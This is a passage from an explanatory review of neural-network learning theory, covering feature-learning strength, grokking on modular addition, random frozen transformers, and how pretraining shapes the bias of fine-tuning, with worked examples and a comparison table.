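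Too much feature learning can also reduce test accuracy. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, trained VGG and ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They varied the output multiplier, with smaller values giving stronger feature learning, and tuned the learning rate separately. Every network reached more than 99% training accuracy, but test accuracy was always highest at an intermediate multiplier. For one network, reducing the multiplier from 1 to 1/16 raised the best test accuracy from 53.57% to 59.76%, and reducing it further lowered the accuracy.

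Yeom and colleagues explain this with a two-layer ReLU network trained to separate two overlapping clouds of points. When the initial weights are very small, the neurons first turn towards particular directions while the loss hardly falls. These directions depend on the training sample, and aligning with them too closely increases the test error. When the initial weights are large, the neurons turn too little, and the network overfits as lazy models do. The best scale balances the two errors. In experiments with generated images of dogs, tuning the scale helped more when the images varied in more independent ways.

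This result is compatible with Petrini and colleagues' account, in which sparse features are harmful for some targets. Both suggest that how strongly a network should learn features depends on the data, and that comparing only the two extremes can miss the best strength.

### Grokking

Some networks fit their training data early but start to generalise only much later, a pattern known as grokking. In the standard example, modular addition, a small transformer receives two numbers between 0 and 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. It soon answers every training example correctly, but its answers to new ones stay poor for a long time and then improve abruptly.

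In 2023 Kumar and colleagues proposed that grokking is a transition from lazy training to feature learning. The network first fits the training examples with its random initial features, which do not suit the task. Its features keep changing slowly, and it generalises once they are good enough. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes the first stage in a two-layer network. The output weights fit the data quickly while the hidden weights hardly move, so the network behaves like a random-feature model. Later, the gradient reaching the hidden layer reflects the task's structure, and the neurons learn features.

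The learned features of successful networks support this account. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, compared transformers that differ in where they normalise their internal signals. All of them eventually represented each number $a$ by waves such as $\cos(2\pi ka/113)$ and $\sin(2\pi ka/113)$, for a few values of $k$. A network can use the trigonometric addition formulas to combine these waves into $\cos(2\pi k(a+b)/113)$, which starts again when the sum reaches 113. The networks in which the waves appeared earlier also generalised earlier.

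The evidence that laziness causes the delay is weaker. Kumar and colleagues made training lazier by multiplying the output by $\alpha$ and dividing the learning rate by $\alpha^2$, which keeps step sizes comparable for the squared error and plain gradient descent. But transformers usually train with a classification loss and an optimiser that adjusts its own step sizes, and Singh and colleagues found that dividing by $\alpha^2$ then changes the effective speed of training. A larger $\alpha$ delayed generalisation under this rule, as expected if laziness causes the delay, but a smaller $\alpha$ delayed it when they kept the learning rate constant, which made the steps comparable. They also found that the features changed continuously, without a clear lazy phase at the start.

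Grokking can occur even when the features don't change. Cullen and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar delays in linear regression and Gaussian processes. The three-neuron network from the beginning shows how. With output weights $(0,2,1)$ it fits both training points exactly but predicts 4 at $t=3$, where the straight line through the points gives 3. With a penalty of $\tfrac\lambda2\|a\|^2$ added to a loss of $\tfrac12\|\Phi a-y\|^2$, and $\lambda=0.001$, the training error stays close to zero while the penalty slowly shrinks the part of the weights that the data do not determine. This part halves every $\ln2/\lambda\approx693$ units of time, and the prediction drifts from 4 towards the minimum-norm value of about 3.17. The test error therefore falls long after the training error has reached zero, even though the hidden weights are frozen.

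Cullen and colleagues also describe grokking as a move between two kinds of solution with different volumes. Near a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ now stands for the "local learning coefficient". For a single weight $\theta$, the coefficient is 1/2 if the loss is $\theta^2$ and 1/4 if it is the flatter $\theta^4$. At $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the interval of acceptable weights is ten times as wide for $\theta^4$ as for $\theta^2$. In their account, the solution that generalises has a smaller coefficient than the one that memorises, so a learner that samples weights according to their fit would eventually favour it. Estimates of the coefficient changed during training at around the time generalisation began. The coefficient does not predict when gradient descent will make the move, which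 depends on the details of training.

### Frozen transformers

Transformers can learn some tasks even when their inner layers stay random. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the embeddings, the vectors that translate words or symbols into the network's internal signals and back. The models learned to do modular and ordinary decimal addition, check whether brackets match, and recall items associated with one another. They could also generate text with some properties of natural language.

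These models have more freedom than a random-feature model. Their trained input vectors pass through the non-linear random layers, so training can adapt the encoding of the symbols to make those layers useful. The experiments therefore show that random transformers already contain useful computations, but not that a linear combination of fixed random features would be enough.

### Why fine-tuning can be lazy and still work

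Language models and many image classifiers are first pretrained on a large, general data set and then fine-tuned for a particular task, often with much less data. Lazy fine-tuning follows the same mathematics as lazy training from random weights, but the kernel is different because the initial features come from pretraining.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, work this out for a very simple network. Its output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each coefficient $\beta_i$ is built from products of a hidden weight and an output weight. After pretraining, the hidden weights stay as they are and the output weights start again at a chosen size. Fine-tuning to an exact fit then minimises a penalty that depends on the initial scale of both layers. Let $b_i$ be the coefficients learned in pretraining. In three limiting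 cases the penalty is:

| Fine-tuning regime | Penalty on the new coefficients | Preferred fits |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | $\sum_i\beta_i^2$ | Small coefficients for all inputs |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | $\sum_i\beta_i^2/\lvert b_i\rvert$ | Large coefficients where pretraining found them |
| Feature learning, independent of pretraining | $\sum_i\lvert\beta_i\rvert$ | Few non-zero coefficients |

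Suppose pretraining gave two input features the coefficients 1 and 0.01, and the only fine-tuning example is the input $(1,1)$ with label 1. The first penalty leads to the coefficients $(0.5,\,0.5)$, and the second to about $(0.99,\,0.01)$. The resulting networks predict 0.5 and 0.99 at the new input $(1,0)$. Both networks are lazy, but the second starts out strongly favouring the feature that mattered in pretraining, which makes learning harder if the new task depends on the other feature.

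The third penalty favours tasks that depend on a few inputs, whether or not those inputs mattered in pretraining. Anguita and colleagues prove that no choice of initial weights can combine the full benefit of the old features with the full preference for few inputs. An intermediate regime has some of both, and performs best when the new task uses only some of the features from pretraining. The network can reach this regime if the earlier layers start with relatively small weights.

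To test this on a larger network, Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it to distinguish the remaining two, repeating this for 50 random splits of the classes. Smaller initial weights in the early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, while larger initial weights throughout the network reduced it. Reducing the output weights before fine-tuning helped when the number of examples was intermediate. The experiments did not control how many features the two tasks shared, so they support the theory's practical predictions more directly than its explanation. They also tested transformers on modular addition, but not large language models.
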